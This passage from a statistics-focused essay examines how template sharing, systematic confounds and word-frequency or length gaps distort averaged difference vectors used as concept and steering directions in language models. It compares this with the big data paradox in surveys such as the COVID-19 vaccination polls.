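where C is the covariance between the two, summed over all dimensions. Stories with the same premise, language and genre have a lot in common, so C is large, and most of the variation cancels before any averaging takes place. With separately drawn stories, C is zero. Matching removed about three quarters of the random variance here, so a quarter as many stories would give the same precision.

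Re-pairing the chosen stories would not change the average. Matching helps because it gives both groups the same premises, languages and genres, which reduces chance differences between them.

The V of 2.5 to 3 is a median, and some concepts need many more stories than others. Egoism versus altruism and truthfulness versus lying were among the slowest 5% to converge in all three models that Scherbakov and colleagues tested. The more similar the words in the two sets of stories, the more slowly the vector converged (a rank correlation of about 0.6). This is probably because stories with similar words also have similar activations, which makes the common direction short compared with the noise.

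A difference vector can be useful even when it averages too few stories to estimate its direction precisely. With eight stories per pole, two independently computed vectors had a cosine below 0.5, yet such a vector ranked a new concept story above a new opposite story between 81% and 93% of the time. The random error points mostly in directions where the two groups do not differ. It adds noise to the scores of individual stories but does not favor either group, so the true difference is still detectable. High accuracy at telling the two groups apart is therefore weak evidence that a direction is precise.

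### When pairs share a template

The V/n law requires independent pairs, but researchers usually write a handful of templates and fill each one with many words, names or questions. Pairs from the same template share its quirks, so they are not independent.

To see the effect, split the random term of pair j from template k into two parts:

e_kj = t_k + p_kj

The part t_k is the template's quirk, which is the same for all its pairs, and p_kj is the quirk of the individual pair. Let V_template and V_pair be their total variances. With T templates and m pairs from each, the average contains T independent template quirks and Tm independent pair quirks, so the expected squared error is

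V_template/T + V_pair/(Tm)

More pairs per template shrink only the second term.

Suppose V_template is 5 and V_pair is 20, so their sum V is still 25. The table shows four ways of collecting 1,000 pairs. The effective number of pairs is V divided by the error. It is the number of fully independent pairs that would give the same error.

| Templates T | Pairs per template m | Squared error | Effective number of pairs | Cosine with w |
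|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 5.02 | 5 | 0.41 |
| 5 | 200 | 1.02 | 25 | 0.70 |
| 100 | 10 | 0.07 | 357 | 0.97 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 0.025 | 1,000 | 0.99 |

Five templates with 200 pairs each are therefore worth about 25 independent pairs. Filling each template with 10,000 words instead of 200 would not help, because the first term stays at 5/5 = 1. Each template in this example is worth at most five independent pairs, the ratio V/V_template. Random halves of the five-template set would still agree at a cosine of about 0.98, because both halves contain all five templates.

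The effective number can also be written with the share of the variance that comes from templates, ρ = V_template/V:

n_eff = n / (1 + (m − 1)·ρ)

Here ρ is only 0.2, so four fifths of the variance belongs to individual pairs. But with m = 200 the denominator is still about 41, so even a modest resemblance between pairs makes averaging much less effective when the groups are large.

Writing a good template takes more work than filling one in, so one pair per template is not always the best plan. If a template costs c_t and each pair within it costs c_p, the error for a given budget is smallest at

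m = √((c_t/c_p)·(V_pair/V_template))

With the variances above and templates that cost 25 times as much as pairs, this gives ten pairs per template.

Template quirks may vary randomly, but a set built from a single template has the same quirk, t_1, in every difference vector, so the set alone can't be used to separate it from the systematic part b. Whether the quirk is systematic or random depends on how the selection method is defined. If the method is to fill in this particular sentence, the quirk is part of b, because every pair the method could produce has it. If the method is to write some suitable sentence and then fill it in, the quirk is random, but the researcher has sampled it only once.

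Word pairs can form such groups without any template. *Actress* and *hostess* both end in *-ess*, so the pairs *actor*/*actress* and *host*/*hostess* share any effect of that ending. Ten such pairs provide only one sample of that effect.

### The same two words in every pair

*Cross-Modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation* (Zeng, Subramani and colleagues, 2026) provides an extreme case. They asked whether a steering vector from text also works on images in models that generate both. For each of eight concepts, they had a language model list 100 subjects and put each one into the same pair of short sentences. For emotion, one pair was "a chef is happy" and "a chef is sad", and other pairs replaced the chef with a teacher, a coach and so on. They recorded the activation at the last word of each sentence and averaged the 100 differences within pairs.

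All 100 emotion pairs therefore contrast the same two words, *happy* and *sad*. Averaging over subjects removes what is specific to chefs and coaches, but not what is specific to *happy*, which also appears in phrases such as "happy birthday" and "happy to help", the second of which has little to do with emotion. Every depth pair contrasts "far away" with "nearby", so the difference in word count is the same in all 100 pairs. Each set samples 100 subjects but only one pair of words for its concept. Using ten pairs of opposite words, such as *cheerful* and *gloomy*, with ten subjects each would average over both subjects and words without requiring more sentences.

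The vectors evidently captured the concept despite the quirks of the two words. Zeng and colleagues added vectors in the middle layers of UniAR, the model where transfer worked best, and vectors from text had on average 84% as much effect on images as vectors from images did. The image vectors came from pictures edited toward each pole, so the last word of a sentence could not have influenced them. For emotion, the text and image vectors had a cosine of 0.47, while random directions would have a cosine within about 0.03 of zero. Text and images would probably have somewhat different directions anyway, so it is unclear how much of the remaining difference comes from the words.

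Bas and Novak used a less extreme version of this design. For each behavior, they wrote five prompts that encourage it and five that discourage it or are neutral, then combined every prompt with the same 20 questions to make 200 examples. The effects of the questions largely cancel because each question appears equally often on both sides. The quirks of the prompts don't cancel this way, and each side averages over only five prompts. Using 200 questions instead of 20 would not reduce that part of the error.

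### Shared voices, story writers and prompt formats

Groups can also come from the people or models that produced the material. In *Steering Follows Geometry, Not Labels*, Kuli (2026) computed emotion directions in Moshi, a speech model. Each direction was the mean activation for recordings of one emotion minus the mean for neutral recordings. Kuli used 800 clips per emotion, but they came from only ten speakers.

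When all ten speakers contributed to every direction, the directions for different emotions looked very similar. Kuli then built each direction from five speakers and compared it with directions built from the other five, so the compared directions had no speakers in common. The similarity between different emotions fell by about a third, and that third had come from the shared speakers rather than from anything the emotions have in common.

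If each speaker contributes equally to the excited and neutral averages, subtracting neutral speech removes the ordinary sound of each voice but leaves the particular ways these ten people's voices change when they become excited. Directions that use the same neutral recordings also share any quirks in those recordings.

The comparison also shows how imprecise the directions are. The anger directions from the two groups of speakers had a cosine of only 0.65, hardly more than the 0.60 between anger in one group and surprise in the other. For happiness, the corresponding cosines were 0.60 and 0.59. If most of this disagreement comes from the speakers, recording more clips from the same ten people would barely help, while recording ten more people would halve the error.

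The stories of Scherbakov and colleagues allow a cleaner comparison because they can be split either at random or by the model that wrote them. Each of the two models wrote 500 stories per pole. Vectors from random halves of that size had a median cosine of about 0.994, while the vectors from the two models' stories had a cosine of only about 0.87. A random half contains stories by both models, so the peculiarities of each model's writing enter both vectors and raise the cosine between them.

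The template formula converts this agreement into an effective number of stories. A cosine of 0.87 implies a variance between writers of about 0.14, in units of the common direction's squared length. Averaging over two writers halves that to 0.07, while the error from individual stories is only about 0.003, so the 1,000 matched stories are worth about 40 independent ones. That figure is rough, because two writers are a very small sample, and it matters only if the direction should not depend on who wrote the stories. Dividing the stories by language or genre also lowered the agreement, to about 0.95 and 0.92. The two poles remained easy to tell apart throughout, and a vector from one writer's stories ranked the other writer's stories correctly more than 99% of the time.

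Prompt formats can matter much more than this. In *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) built steering vectors from the same questions in seven formats. The formats differed in whether the answer was already filled in, whether an instruction came first, and whether the prompt included five worked examples. Within one format, vectors from 5 to 30 samples varied widely, but vectors from 200 to 500 samples had cosine similarities above 0.99. (Each dataset has 1,000 samples and 500 were used for evaluation, so the larger draws probably overlapped.) Between formats, the similarities ranged from 0.07 to 0.86.

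Part of that gap may reflect a real difference in how the model represents the behavior, since the researchers recorded the activation at the answer in some formats and before it in others. But the vectors from all seven formats steered the model in the intended direction on average, and none was clearly the best. A researcher who had tried only one format would have seen agreement above 0.99 and had no sign that another reasonable format produces a different vector.

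### Clark's argument about sampled words

*The Language-as-Fixed-Effect Fallacy* (Clark, 1973) describes this problem in psychology experiments on language. Clark argued that researchers treated their participants as a sample of all people but treated their words as if no other words existed. Suppose 50 people read 20 nouns and 20 verbs, and a few of the nouns happen to be unusually easy. All 50 people will read those nouns faster. An experimenter who accounts only for variation between people will then mistake a quirk of the list for a fact about nouns. Testing 500 people would not help, because they would all read the same 40 words. The words correspond to the templates above, and the people correspond to the pairs within them.

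Clark's remedy was a test that counts both kinds of variation. One first computes a statistic F1 that treats people as the random sample, and a statistic F2 that does the same for words. The combined value is

min F′ = F1·F2 / (F1 + F2)

which is always smaller than either of the two. Schuurman (2011) gives an example in which an effect was significant by F1 and marginally significant by F2, but nowhere near significant by min F′ (p = 0.195).

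In *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy*, Forster and Dickinson used simulations to measure how much the mistake matters. In extreme cases, using F1 or F2 alone produced false positives at least ten times as often as intended. They also found that min F′ is too conservative when the words vary little.

Schuurman reports a reasonable objection to Clark from work by Raaijmakers and colleagues in 1999 and 2003. Experimenters rarely draw their words at random. They match words across conditions or rotate them between conditions, which removes much of the variation that worried Clark. If they do this carefully, F1 is enough.

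Matched pairs follow the same idea, and in the stories of Scherbakov and colleagues they reduced V from about 11 to less than 3. But matching cancels only what a template adds equally to both sides. Each matched pair of stories had a single writer, so that writer's general style had already canceled, yet the two writers' vectors agreed at only 0.87. The remaining difference was in how each writer contrasts a concept with its opposite, which is what V_template measures. Estimating V_template takes at least two templates, and 100 sentences that end in *happy* or *sad* provide only one.

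## Why systematic confounds survive and look more certain

The V/n law assumed that b = 0. If the pairs do have a systematic confound, the error of the averaged direction has two parts:

d̄ − w = b + ē

Here ē is the mean of the n random terms. The squared length of the error is then

‖d̄ − w‖² = ‖b‖² + 2b·ē + ‖ē‖²

The middle term averages to zero because ē does, and the last term averages to V/n, which leaves

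E‖d̄ − w‖² = ‖b‖² + V/n

Statisticians call the first part the squared bias and the second part the variance. Adding pairs shrinks only the variance, so the expected squared error can approach ‖b‖² but never fall below it.

The systematic and random parts of the squared error are equal when n = V/‖b‖². If a confound is half as long as the concept direction and V is about 4, as the word2vec cosines suggested for relations such as male and female, the parts are equal at 16 pairs. Random error would therefore be larger than systematic error for the eleven male–female pairs of Park and colleagues. Scherbakov and colleagues used 1,000 matched stories per pole, far more than 16. Their squared random error is only about 0.003, so a confound with 5% of the direction's length would add about as much squared error as the random part.

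### The example with a confound added

Return to the example with w of length 1 and V = 25, and add a confound b of length 0.5 at right angles to w. The cosine with w becomes about

1/√(1 + ‖b‖² + V/n)

The table also gives the split-half agreement, the cosine similarity between the directions averaged over two separate halves of the pair set. Both directions contain w + b, whose squared length is 1.25, and each is averaged over only n/2 pairs, so their expected cosine is about 1.25/(1.25 + 2V/n).

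| Pairs n | Expected squared error | Share due to the confound | Cosine with w | Split-half agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.75 | 9% | 0.52 | 0.20 |
| 100 | 0.50 | 50% | 0.82 | 0.71 |
| 1,000 | 0.275 | 91% | 0.89 | 0.96 |

With 10 pairs, removing the confound would raise the cosine only from 0.52 to 0.53, because nearly all of the error is random. The directions from the two halves also differ greatly, so a researcher who compared them would see that the direction is unreliable.

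With 100 pairs, the confound and the random error contribute 0.25 each. Removing the confound would raise the cosine from 0.82 to 0.89, about as much as adding 900 pairs of the same kind would.

With 1,000 pairs, the random part has fallen to 0.025, and more averaging would help little. The cosine can never exceed 1/√1.25 = 0.894, so even a million pairs would leave the average about 27 degrees from w. The halves now look almost the same, at 16 degrees apart, but each is 29 degrees from w.

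Split-half agreement measures how precisely the pairs determine w + b. The confound b raises this agreement slightly because both halves contain b. Without b, the three figures would be 0.17, 0.67 and 0.95.

Some real vectors converge after few pairs because every pair contains much the same contrast. Two of the prompt formats that Braun tested encouraged or discouraged a behavior with an instruction written for it as a whole, and left the answer blank. With these formats, the average of ten pairs had a cosine above 0.95 with the full-data vector for most of the 36 behaviors. After correction for overlap, this implies a V of about 1, compared with about 24 for the usual format, which has the answer filled in and no instruction.

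The common direction in the instruction formats includes every difference between the two instructions, whether it relates to the behavior or only to the wording. These vectors converged faster than the others but did not steer clearly better, so their faster convergence did not indicate a better direction.

We can sometimes predict what b will contain from the selection method alone. *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models* (2026) considers steering vectors that contrast a model's successes and failures on a task whose labels are "entailment" and "contradiction". If the failures fall mostly on one label, the difference vector will approximate the mean activation for one label minus the mean for the other. It may then push the model toward a label regardless of what the sentences mean. Collecting more successes and failures from the same model would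 only make the estimate of that label difference more precise.

### Intervals around the wrong value

A confidence interval makes the false certainty easier to see. The component of the averaged direction along b should be zero, because w is at right angles to b, but it approaches 0.5 as the number of pairs grows.

Suppose this component varies from pair to pair with a standard deviation of 1. If the variation is roughly normal, the component points in the opposite direction from the confound in about 31% of the pairs, so the list doesn't look obviously lopsided. The standard error of the average over n pairs is 1/√n.

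| Pairs n | Standard errors from zero | Typical 95% interval | How often the interval includes zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.6 | −0.12 to 1.12 | about 65% |
| 100 | 5 | 0.30 to 0.70 | about 0.1% |
| 1,000 | 16 | 0.44 to 0.56 | practically never |

The formula for the interval works correctly. In all three rows, the interval includes 0.5, the value this way of choosing pairs produces on average, about 95% of the time. The interval accounts for chance variation in which pairs the researcher draws, but not for a systematic fault in how the researcher draws them.

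Suppose b comes from word frequency and the female words in the list tend to be rarer. With 10 pairs, a cautious researcher would draw no conclusion about frequency. With 100, the same researcher would find an effect five standard errors from zero and might report that the model associates femininity with rare words. That claim would be false, because the effect comes from the choice of words in the list, but the larger sample would make it look better supported.

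### The confound's share of the vector

The expected squared length of the average is 1 + 0.25 + V/n, where the three terms come from the concept, the confound and the random error. As the number of pairs grows, the random error shrinks, so the concept and the confound each make up more of the total. The confound's share rises from 7% with 10 pairs to 17% with 100 and 20% with 1,000, while the concept's share rises from 27% to 67% to 78%. Both shares rise in the same proportion because the confound stays half as long as the concept.

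This matters for steering vectors because researchers often rescale them to a set length. Panickssery and colleagues standardized the lengths across behaviors before applying multipliers. *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) rescales each averaged direction to the mean length of the behavior vectors in the same layer, so that within each layer a given coefficient adds a vector of the same length for every behavior.

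Without rescaling, the component along b would average 0.5 for any number of pairs. If the researcher rescales the vector to length 1, this component is about 0.26 with 10 pairs, 0.41 with 100 and 0.44 with 1,000. At the same steering strength, the vector from 1,000 pairs pushes the model about 1.7 times as hard along both the confound and the concept as the vector from 10 pairs does. The researcher would see the intended effect and the side effect grow together, and could easily mistake the side effect for part of the concept.

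Vectors with less random error can also be used at higher strengths. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) varied the number of examples behind a steering vector for a vegan persona and tried coefficients from 1 to 10. Vectors from small datasets worked best at low coefficients. With more data, performance kept improving as the coefficient rose, and text quality collapsed only at higher values. This is a benefit, but doubling the coefficient also doubles the push along any confound in the vector.

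In image generation, for example, an age direction computed mostly from examples of old men also contains gender, as *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Text Embedding Interpolation for Continuous Image Steering* (2026) illustrates. The paper's method then scales each direction to length 1, which removes differences in length between concepts but does not change the proportion of gender to age.

*Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* measured the damage from skewing a dataset without changing its size. The researchers took ten concepts from AxBench, a steering benchmark, and sorted the example instructions into five topics. One dataset kept the natural mix of topics, while another of equal size drew about 90% of its examples from a single topic. They built each concept's steering vector by taking its mean activation and subtracting the overall mean of the concepts.

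With the skewed data, the vectors had a cosine of 0.849 with the topic direction, so the topic made up about 72% of their squared length, compared with 20% in the example above. Their steering score fell from 0.565 to 0.306.

### When a longer list makes the estimate worse

Adding pairs from the same source never raises the expected error, because V/n falls and ‖b‖² stays the same. In the example, 1,000 confounded pairs are better than 100, and 100 are better than 10. The danger is that the apparent error falls toward zero while the actual error levels off at ‖b‖².

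More pairs can make the estimate worse if they come from a worse source. Fifty balanced pairs with no systematic confound have an expected squared error of 25/50 = 0.50. Now add 950 pairs with the same V but with a confound of length 0.8. They make up 95% of the new list, so its overall bias is 0.95 × 0.8 = 0.76, and the expected squared error is

0.76² + 25/1,000 ≈ 0.60

The cosine with w falls from 0.82 to 0.79, even though the list is twenty times as long. Meanwhile, the agreement between random halves rises from 0.50 to 0.97.

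The first few additions would have helped. With m extra pairs, the expected squared error is

(0.8·m/(50 + m))² + 25/(50 + m)

This falls to about 0.40 at 32 extra pairs, because the random error shrinks faster than the bias grows. It climbs back to 0.50 at about 180 extra pairs and approaches 0.64 as the list grows without limit. An improvement in the direction after adding a few dozen pairs is therefore not evidence that adding hundreds more would help.

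Adding pairs without limit eventually makes the estimate worse if their squared bias exceeds the random error of the original list. If the original list has 50 balanced pairs, the confound must be longer than 0.71 to do harm, so pairs with the earlier confound of 0.5 would still have helped. With 200 balanced pairs, any confound longer than 0.35 would do harm.

Longer lists are likely to contain worse-matched words, because English has few pairs like *uncle* and *aunt*, and a researcher who lists the obvious ones first must then turn to looser matches. *Tailor* and *seamstress*, for instance, differ in the kind of work as well as in gender. A rule for accepting looser matches can also skew the pairs the same way each time, for example by allowing a rare female word wherever no common one exists.

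Automatic expansion drops the matching altogether. *SemAxis* (2018) describes a method for placing words on scales such as good to bad. It starts with one word for each end, adds the closest words to each in the vector space, and takes the difference between the two group averages. The expansion is meant to make the result less sensitive to the choice of starting words, and averaging does reduce their individual quirks. But the closest words to *good* need not correspond to the closest words to *bad*. If one starting word is more informal than the other, its neighbors may well be more informal too, and adding them would preserve that difference.

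Such methods can lengthen a list quickly. *The Grievance Dictionary* (2020), a project on threatening language, started with 1,951 words from human participants, then added related words from WordNet, a database of word meanings, and each word's ten nearest neighbors in GloVe. Removing duplicates left 24,322 words. The project was building a dictionary, so it did not need matched pairs, but anyone who expands a list this way to make pairs would have to check separately that they match.

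*Adjusting Interpretable Dimensions in Embedding Space with Human Judgments* (2024) calls the choice of starting pairs in earlier work ad hoc. It notes that the resulting direction depends strongly on which pairs researchers choose, how many they choose and how they combine them. Lists of different lengths usually also differ in how their makers found the words, so the effect of the number of pairs is hard to judge on its own.

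### The big data paradox

Survey researchers have a similar problem when a large sample does not represent the population. Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, gives an exact formula for the error. Let X be a person's answer, and let R be 1 if the survey records that answer and 0 otherwise. If the survey records a fraction f of the population, the error of its average is the covariance of R and X, taken over the whole population, divided by f. The standard deviation of R is √(f(1 − f)), so one can rewrite the error as

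sample mean − population mean = ρ · √((1 − f)/f) · σ

Here σ is the standard deviation of X in the population, and ρ is the correlation between a person's answer and whether the survey records it. Random sampling keeps ρ extremely close to zero. Without it, ρ can be much larger, although it may still look tiny.

Meng's main example is the 2016 US presidential election. He guesses that all the polls in the final weeks together reached up to 1% of eligible voters, or about 2.3 million people. From a large election survey, he estimates ρ at about −0.005 for Donald Trump's supporters, who were slightly less likely to report their choice. With f = 0.01 and an evenly split population, the formula gives an error of about 2.5 percentage points. A random sample of 400 people would be equally accurate. The usual margin of error is about 0.06 points for 2.3 million people and 5 points for 400.

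In the same case, more responses need not reduce the error. In an evenly divided population, a ρ of this size arises if 0.95% of Trump's supporters and 1.05% of everyone else report their choice. Trump's share of the sample is then 47.5% instead of 50%. If pollsters doubled both response rates, his share would still be 47.5%. This 2.5-point gap corresponds to b.

Meng calls this the big data paradox: "The bigger the data, the surer we fool ourselves." He calculated that a 95% interval includes the true value more than half the time while the bias is less than two standard errors, but almost never when the bias exceeds five. The three intervals for the confounded example follow the same pattern. A small sample gives some protection against bias because its wider interval is more likely to include the true value.

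### Three surveys of vaccination

*Unrepresentative big surveys significantly overestimated US vaccine uptake* (Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues, 2021) examined three online surveys that asked American adults whether they had received a COVID-19 vaccine, and compared the answers with the official count of first doses from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). The margins in the table are approximate and follow from the sample sizes and the published adjustments for weighting.

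| Survey | Average number of responses | 95% margin from sampling alone | Error in May 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Axios–Ipsos | 1,000 per wave | ±3 points | 4.2 points |
| Census Household Pulse | 75,000 per wave | ±0.8 points | 14 points |
| Delphi–Facebook | 250,000 per week | ±0.2 points | 17 points |

The smallest survey's intervals included the official figure in 10 of 11 waves. The Census survey's intervals missed it in almost every wave, and the Delphi–Facebook intervals were too narrow to see on the published graph. In April 2021, the Delphi–Facebook survey collected a quarter of a million responses a week, but its estimate of the national vaccination rate was only as accurate as one from a random sample of fewer than ten people. By the same measure, the 1,000 confounded pairs in the example are equivalent to about 91 pairs without a confound.

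The Delphi–Facebook survey recruited active Facebook users. Even after weighting, people with at most a high-school education made up 21% of its sample, compared with 39% of American adults. This group was less likely to be vaccinated, which explains part of the overestimate. But their underrepresentation can't fully explain the errors in both large surveys, because the Census survey did weight by education and still overestimated vaccination by more than ten points.

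Small surveys were not always accurate either. Bradley and colleagues also checked three other small or medium-sized online surveys, and two missed the official figure. Axios–Ipsos did better because of how it recruited people, including giving tablets and internet access to those who had none. Likewise, a short list of word pairs is better than a long one only if its pairs are better matched.

The same pattern appeared in India. *Exploring the big data paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* (Yang, Dempsey and colleagues, 2023) compared the Indian version of the Facebook survey, which had a median of 25,000 responses a week, with a telephone survey of about 2,700. The Facebook survey was typically off by 39 percentage points and the telephone survey by 16.

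### How far the comparison goes

Averages over word pairs and averages over survey responses share the main problem. Both have a steady error and a random error, and the usual interval reflects only the random one. You can't detect the steady error from the data alone. Meng points out that everyone in a sample has R = 1, so the sample gives no direct information about how the people it missed would have answered. Similarly, difference vectors from a single source identify only the sum w + b.

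Bias also matters less when a survey is used for comparisons, because a bias that stays the same cancels out. Reinhart and Tibshirani (2021), in *Big data, big problems*, replied to an early version of the vaccine study on behalf of the team that ran the Delphi–Facebook survey. They accept that the survey overestimated vaccination, but they designed it to detect changes over time and differences between places. They calculated that it ranked the states by vaccination rate on March 27, 2021 as well as a random sample of nearly 4,000 people would have.

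Yang and colleagues found the same for changes over time. The American survey's typical error was 12.8 points for the vaccination rate but only 0.7 points for the week-to-week change. Bradley and colleagues object that the big surveys overestimated the growth in vaccination as well. The two findings are compatible, because an error of 0.7 points a week adds up to about 10 points over 14 weeks.

The equivalent for averaged directions is to subtract one from another. If both contain the same confound b, it cancels: (w₁ + b) − (w₂ + b) = w₁ − w₂. If their confounds differ, the difference between the confounds remains. Subtracting Xu and Sun's utilitarian vector from their Kantian one would remove the large part the two vectors share. The result represents the contrast between the two concepts, not either concept alone.

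The comparison with surveys fails when a sample covers nearly the whole population. The blog post *unrepresentative big surveys* (2021), which discusses the vaccine study, explains that a survey of 99% of a population has almost no error even if its sampling is somewhat biased. In Meng's formula, the factor √((1 − f)/f) goes to zero as f approaches 1. But using every word pair in a vocabulary does not necessarily remove b. If the female words are rarer than their male partners on average, the complete list would have a nonzero mean gap, and its average would still contain b.

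This is because the two averages have different targets. A survey estimates the average answer in the population, and Meng's formula assumes that each recorded answer is correct. The word pairs are meant to estimate w, but each difference vector already contains other properties besides the concept, so b resembles a misleading survey question more than a poor choice of respondents. Reinhart and Tibshirani point out that people may answer surveys incorrectly, and that ρ then no longer has a clear meaning. A pair set can have both faults. For example, keeping only single-token words is a form of selection, but a frequency gap within a pair would distort that pair's difference vector however the researcher had selected it.

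The vaccine study also depended on an official count that did not come from the surveys. Researchers have no independent measurement of w, so they can't calculate the total error of an averaged direction in this way. But they can measure the gap in a property, such as word frequency or length, across the pairs they use.

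## Systematic gaps found in real pair sets

A measurable confound adds ḡ·c to the averaged direction, where ḡ is the confound's mean gap and c is its effect per unit. This happens in a real pair set only if the pairs have a nonzero mean gap and the model's vectors change with the confound. Most of the evidence establishes only one of these conditions. The main exception is a 2026 experiment with prompts, in which the researchers created the gap themselves.

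### Overlap with the frequency direction in LLaMA-2

Park and colleagues treated word frequency as one of their 27 concepts and estimated its direction from 32 pairs of common and uncommon synonyms. A word can be common or rare whatever its gender or grammatical form, so this direction should be perpendicular to most of the others. Under the ordinary dot product, however, it overlaps strongly with many concepts that should be separate from it. These overlaps are much smaller under the causal inner product.

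One explanation is that the averages also capture differences in word frequency. Many of the other concepts pair a basic word with a longer one derived from it, such as *able* and *unable* or *begin* and *beginner*. If the derived word is usually rarer, each of these averages will include a frequency difference and overlap with the frequency direction.

The other explanation is the geometry of the space. The softmax does not fix the angles between concept directions, so the plural and rarity directions could have a positive cosine similarity even if every plural were as common as its singular.

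A two-dimensional example with invented numbers shows that both explanations predict a large drop under the causal inner product. Suppose the vocabulary varies about three times as much along a frequency axis as along a second axis. The averaged plural direction is (1, 0.5), with 0.5 along the frequency axis, so its ordinary cosine with that axis is 0.45.

- If the true plural direction is (1, 0) and the 0.5 leaked in from rarer plurals, the causal cosine is 0.16. The causal inner product divides by the variance along each axis, which gives the leaked part little weight.
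- If the true plural direction is (1, 0.5), nothing leaked, and plurality and frequency vary independently over the vocabulary, the causal cosine is exactly zero.

Overlaps that become "much smaller" fit either case. In the first case, the average still contains its 0.5 of frequency, because changing the inner product does not change the average's direction.

Other results from the same comparison suggest that uneven geometry explains at least part of the pattern, though they don't rule out some leakage as well. Under the ordinary inner product, the English–French direction overlaps little with the other language directions. Under the causal inner product, it overlaps strongly with French–German and French–Spanish, which also involve French, and stays nearly perpendicular to German–Spanish, which does not. Merely playing down a leaked confound would not be expected to reveal these sensible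 relationships. In Gemma-2B, a newer model, only the causal inner product captures the relations between concepts.

The sign of each overlap would help to separate the explanations, but Park and colleagues plot only absolute values. If leakage is the cause, the overlap should be positive for concepts whose second word is usually rarer, negative where the second word is usually more common, and larger in magnitude where the mean frequency gap is larger. A researcher could check this by comparing the 26 overlaps with the mean frequency gaps of the 26 pair lists. A more direct test would rebuild each average from pairs with a mean frequency gap of zero, which should remove overlap from leakage but not overlap from geometry.

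The frequency direction complicates either test because it is itself an average over imperfect pairs. In the example pair, *terrible* is rarer than *bad*, but it also has a stronger meaning and five more letters. If the other pairs differ in the same ways, a concept could overlap with this direction because of intensity or length rather than frequency.

### Length gaps in the Bigger Analogy Test Set

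Character length is the easiest gap to compute because it requires only the words. Park and colleagues took most of their pairs from BATS. The dataset site Hugging Face displays part of BATS in a collection of analogy questions, and the table covers every pair displayed there for four relations. Each gap is the number of letters in the second word minus the number in the first.

| Relation | Pairs | Mean gap | Standard deviation | Range |
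|---|---|---|---|---|
| male ⇒ female | 9 | +1.1 | 2.7 | −4 to +5 |
| adjective ⇒ comparative | 12 | +1.8 | 0.4 | +1 to +2 |
| verb ⇒ verb + ment | 4 | +4.0 | 0 | +4 in every pair |
| thing ⇒ color | 10 | −1.7 | 1.8 | −5 to +1 |

The gaps for comparatives and for nouns in *-ment* are clearly systematic. English forms these words with a suffix, so the second word is longer in all 16 pairs and the average keeps nearly all of the difference in length.

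The gap for colors also looks systematic. Common color words are short, while the names of things that have a color can be as long as *toothpaste* or *sapphire*. The mean gap is three standard errors below zero, but three of the ten pairs end in *white* and three in *red*, so they provide less evidence than ten independent pairs would.

Nine pairs are too few to classify the male–female gap. A 95% interval for the mean runs from about −0.9 to +3.2 letters. The nine pairs are also of two kinds. Five form the female word with *-ess* or *-woman*, such as *lion* and *lioness* or *chairman* and *chairwoman*, and their gaps are all +2 or +3. The other four use unrelated or irregular words, and their gaps scatter widely:

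- *stallion* and *mare*: −4
- *bull* and *cow*: −1
- *nephew* and *niece*: −1
- *son* and *daughter*: +5

The mean length gap is +2.2 for the first kind and −0.25 for the second, so whether length is a systematic confound in a male–female list depends on the mix of the two kinds. Adding *heiress*, *hostess* and *waitress* to the list would make the gap larger and more consistent.

The single-token rule of Park and colleagues does not remove differences in word length. Both words in every pair have the same token count, but their examples include *agree* and *agreement*, which differ by four letters, and *actor* and *actress*, which differ by two. The rule may still reduce the male–female length gap somewhat, because the tokenizer is more likely to split long words. The rule excluded *princess*, for example, because the tokenizer splits it.

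The most consistent gaps in the table are also the hardest to call confounds. A noun in *-ment* is always longer than its verb, so choosing different words can't separate length from this concept. Comparatives are almost always longer than their adjectives, with rare exceptions such as *little* and *less*. For gender and color, the gap depends on which words the researcher picks. The pair *ant* and *black*, from Park and colleagues, goes against the trend for colors.

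The table gives only the mean gap ḡ and does not show whether the number of letters affects the vectors. A language model receives each token as a unit, not as a string of letters, so c may be small for length itself. A length gap might matter more as a sign of other differences, such as a shared suffix or a gap in frequency.

### Frequency gaps depend on the text

Ideally, researchers would measure a frequency gap by counting words in the model's training data. Meta has not released that data for LLaMA-2, so they have to use a substitute such as Wikipedia.

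Valentini, Sosa and colleagues (2022) report in *Investigating the Frequency Distortion of Word Embeddings* that the 2021 English Wikipedia contains *he* about 11.7 million times and *she* about 3.5 million times. *He* is 3.3 times as common, so natural log frequency falls by 1.2 from the male word to the female word.

One pair is not enough to tell whether the gap is consistent across pairs. Wikipedia has several times as many biographies of men as of women, which suggests that it is, at least for words that refer to people. Words such as *actor* and *son* would tend to appear more often than *actress* and *daughter*. Romantic fiction could have a smaller or reversed gap, so the same list of pairs may be nearly balanced for a model trained on one body of text and unbalanced for a model trained on another.

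### Changing a word's frequency on purpose

Two older studies tested directly whether word frequency changes a difference vector. In *Double-Hard Debias* (2020), Wang, Lin and colleagues wanted to remove gender stereotypes from GloVe word vectors. The standard method estimates a gender direction from ten pairs, such as *woman* and *man* or *daughter* and *son*, and subtracts each word's component along it. Wang and colleagues suspected that word frequency distorts this direction.

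They trained GloVe on a billion-word corpus, then duplicated the sentences containing *boy* and trained it again. This made *boy* about twice as common while keeping the kinds of context around it the same. The length of the difference vector for *boy* and *girl* changed by 5.8%, compared with 1.8% for *man* and *woman*. Its cosines with the other gender difference vectors also changed more than the other cosines did. Duplicating the sentences containing *daughter* had a similar effect on its pair.

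The 1.8% change is a rough estimate of how much a vector moves when its own words are unaltered. The remainder is evidence that frequency has an effect, meaning that c is not zero. The experiment altered only one of the ten pairs, so it did not create a systematic gap, and an average over all ten would contain only a tenth of the shift. If the female words were rarer in all ten pairs, the shifts would add up.

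As a remedy, Wang and colleagues also proposed removing one of the directions along which the word vectors vary most before removing gender. They then trained a system to identify who a pronoun refers to, and compared its scores on sentences that match gender stereotypes with those on sentences that contradict them. The difference was 29.0 points with the original vectors, 19.7 after the standard method and 7.7 after theirs. This is weaker evidence about frequency than the retraining experiment, because the extra direction may have contained something besides frequency. They chose it by trying each candidate and keeping the one that reduced bias most.

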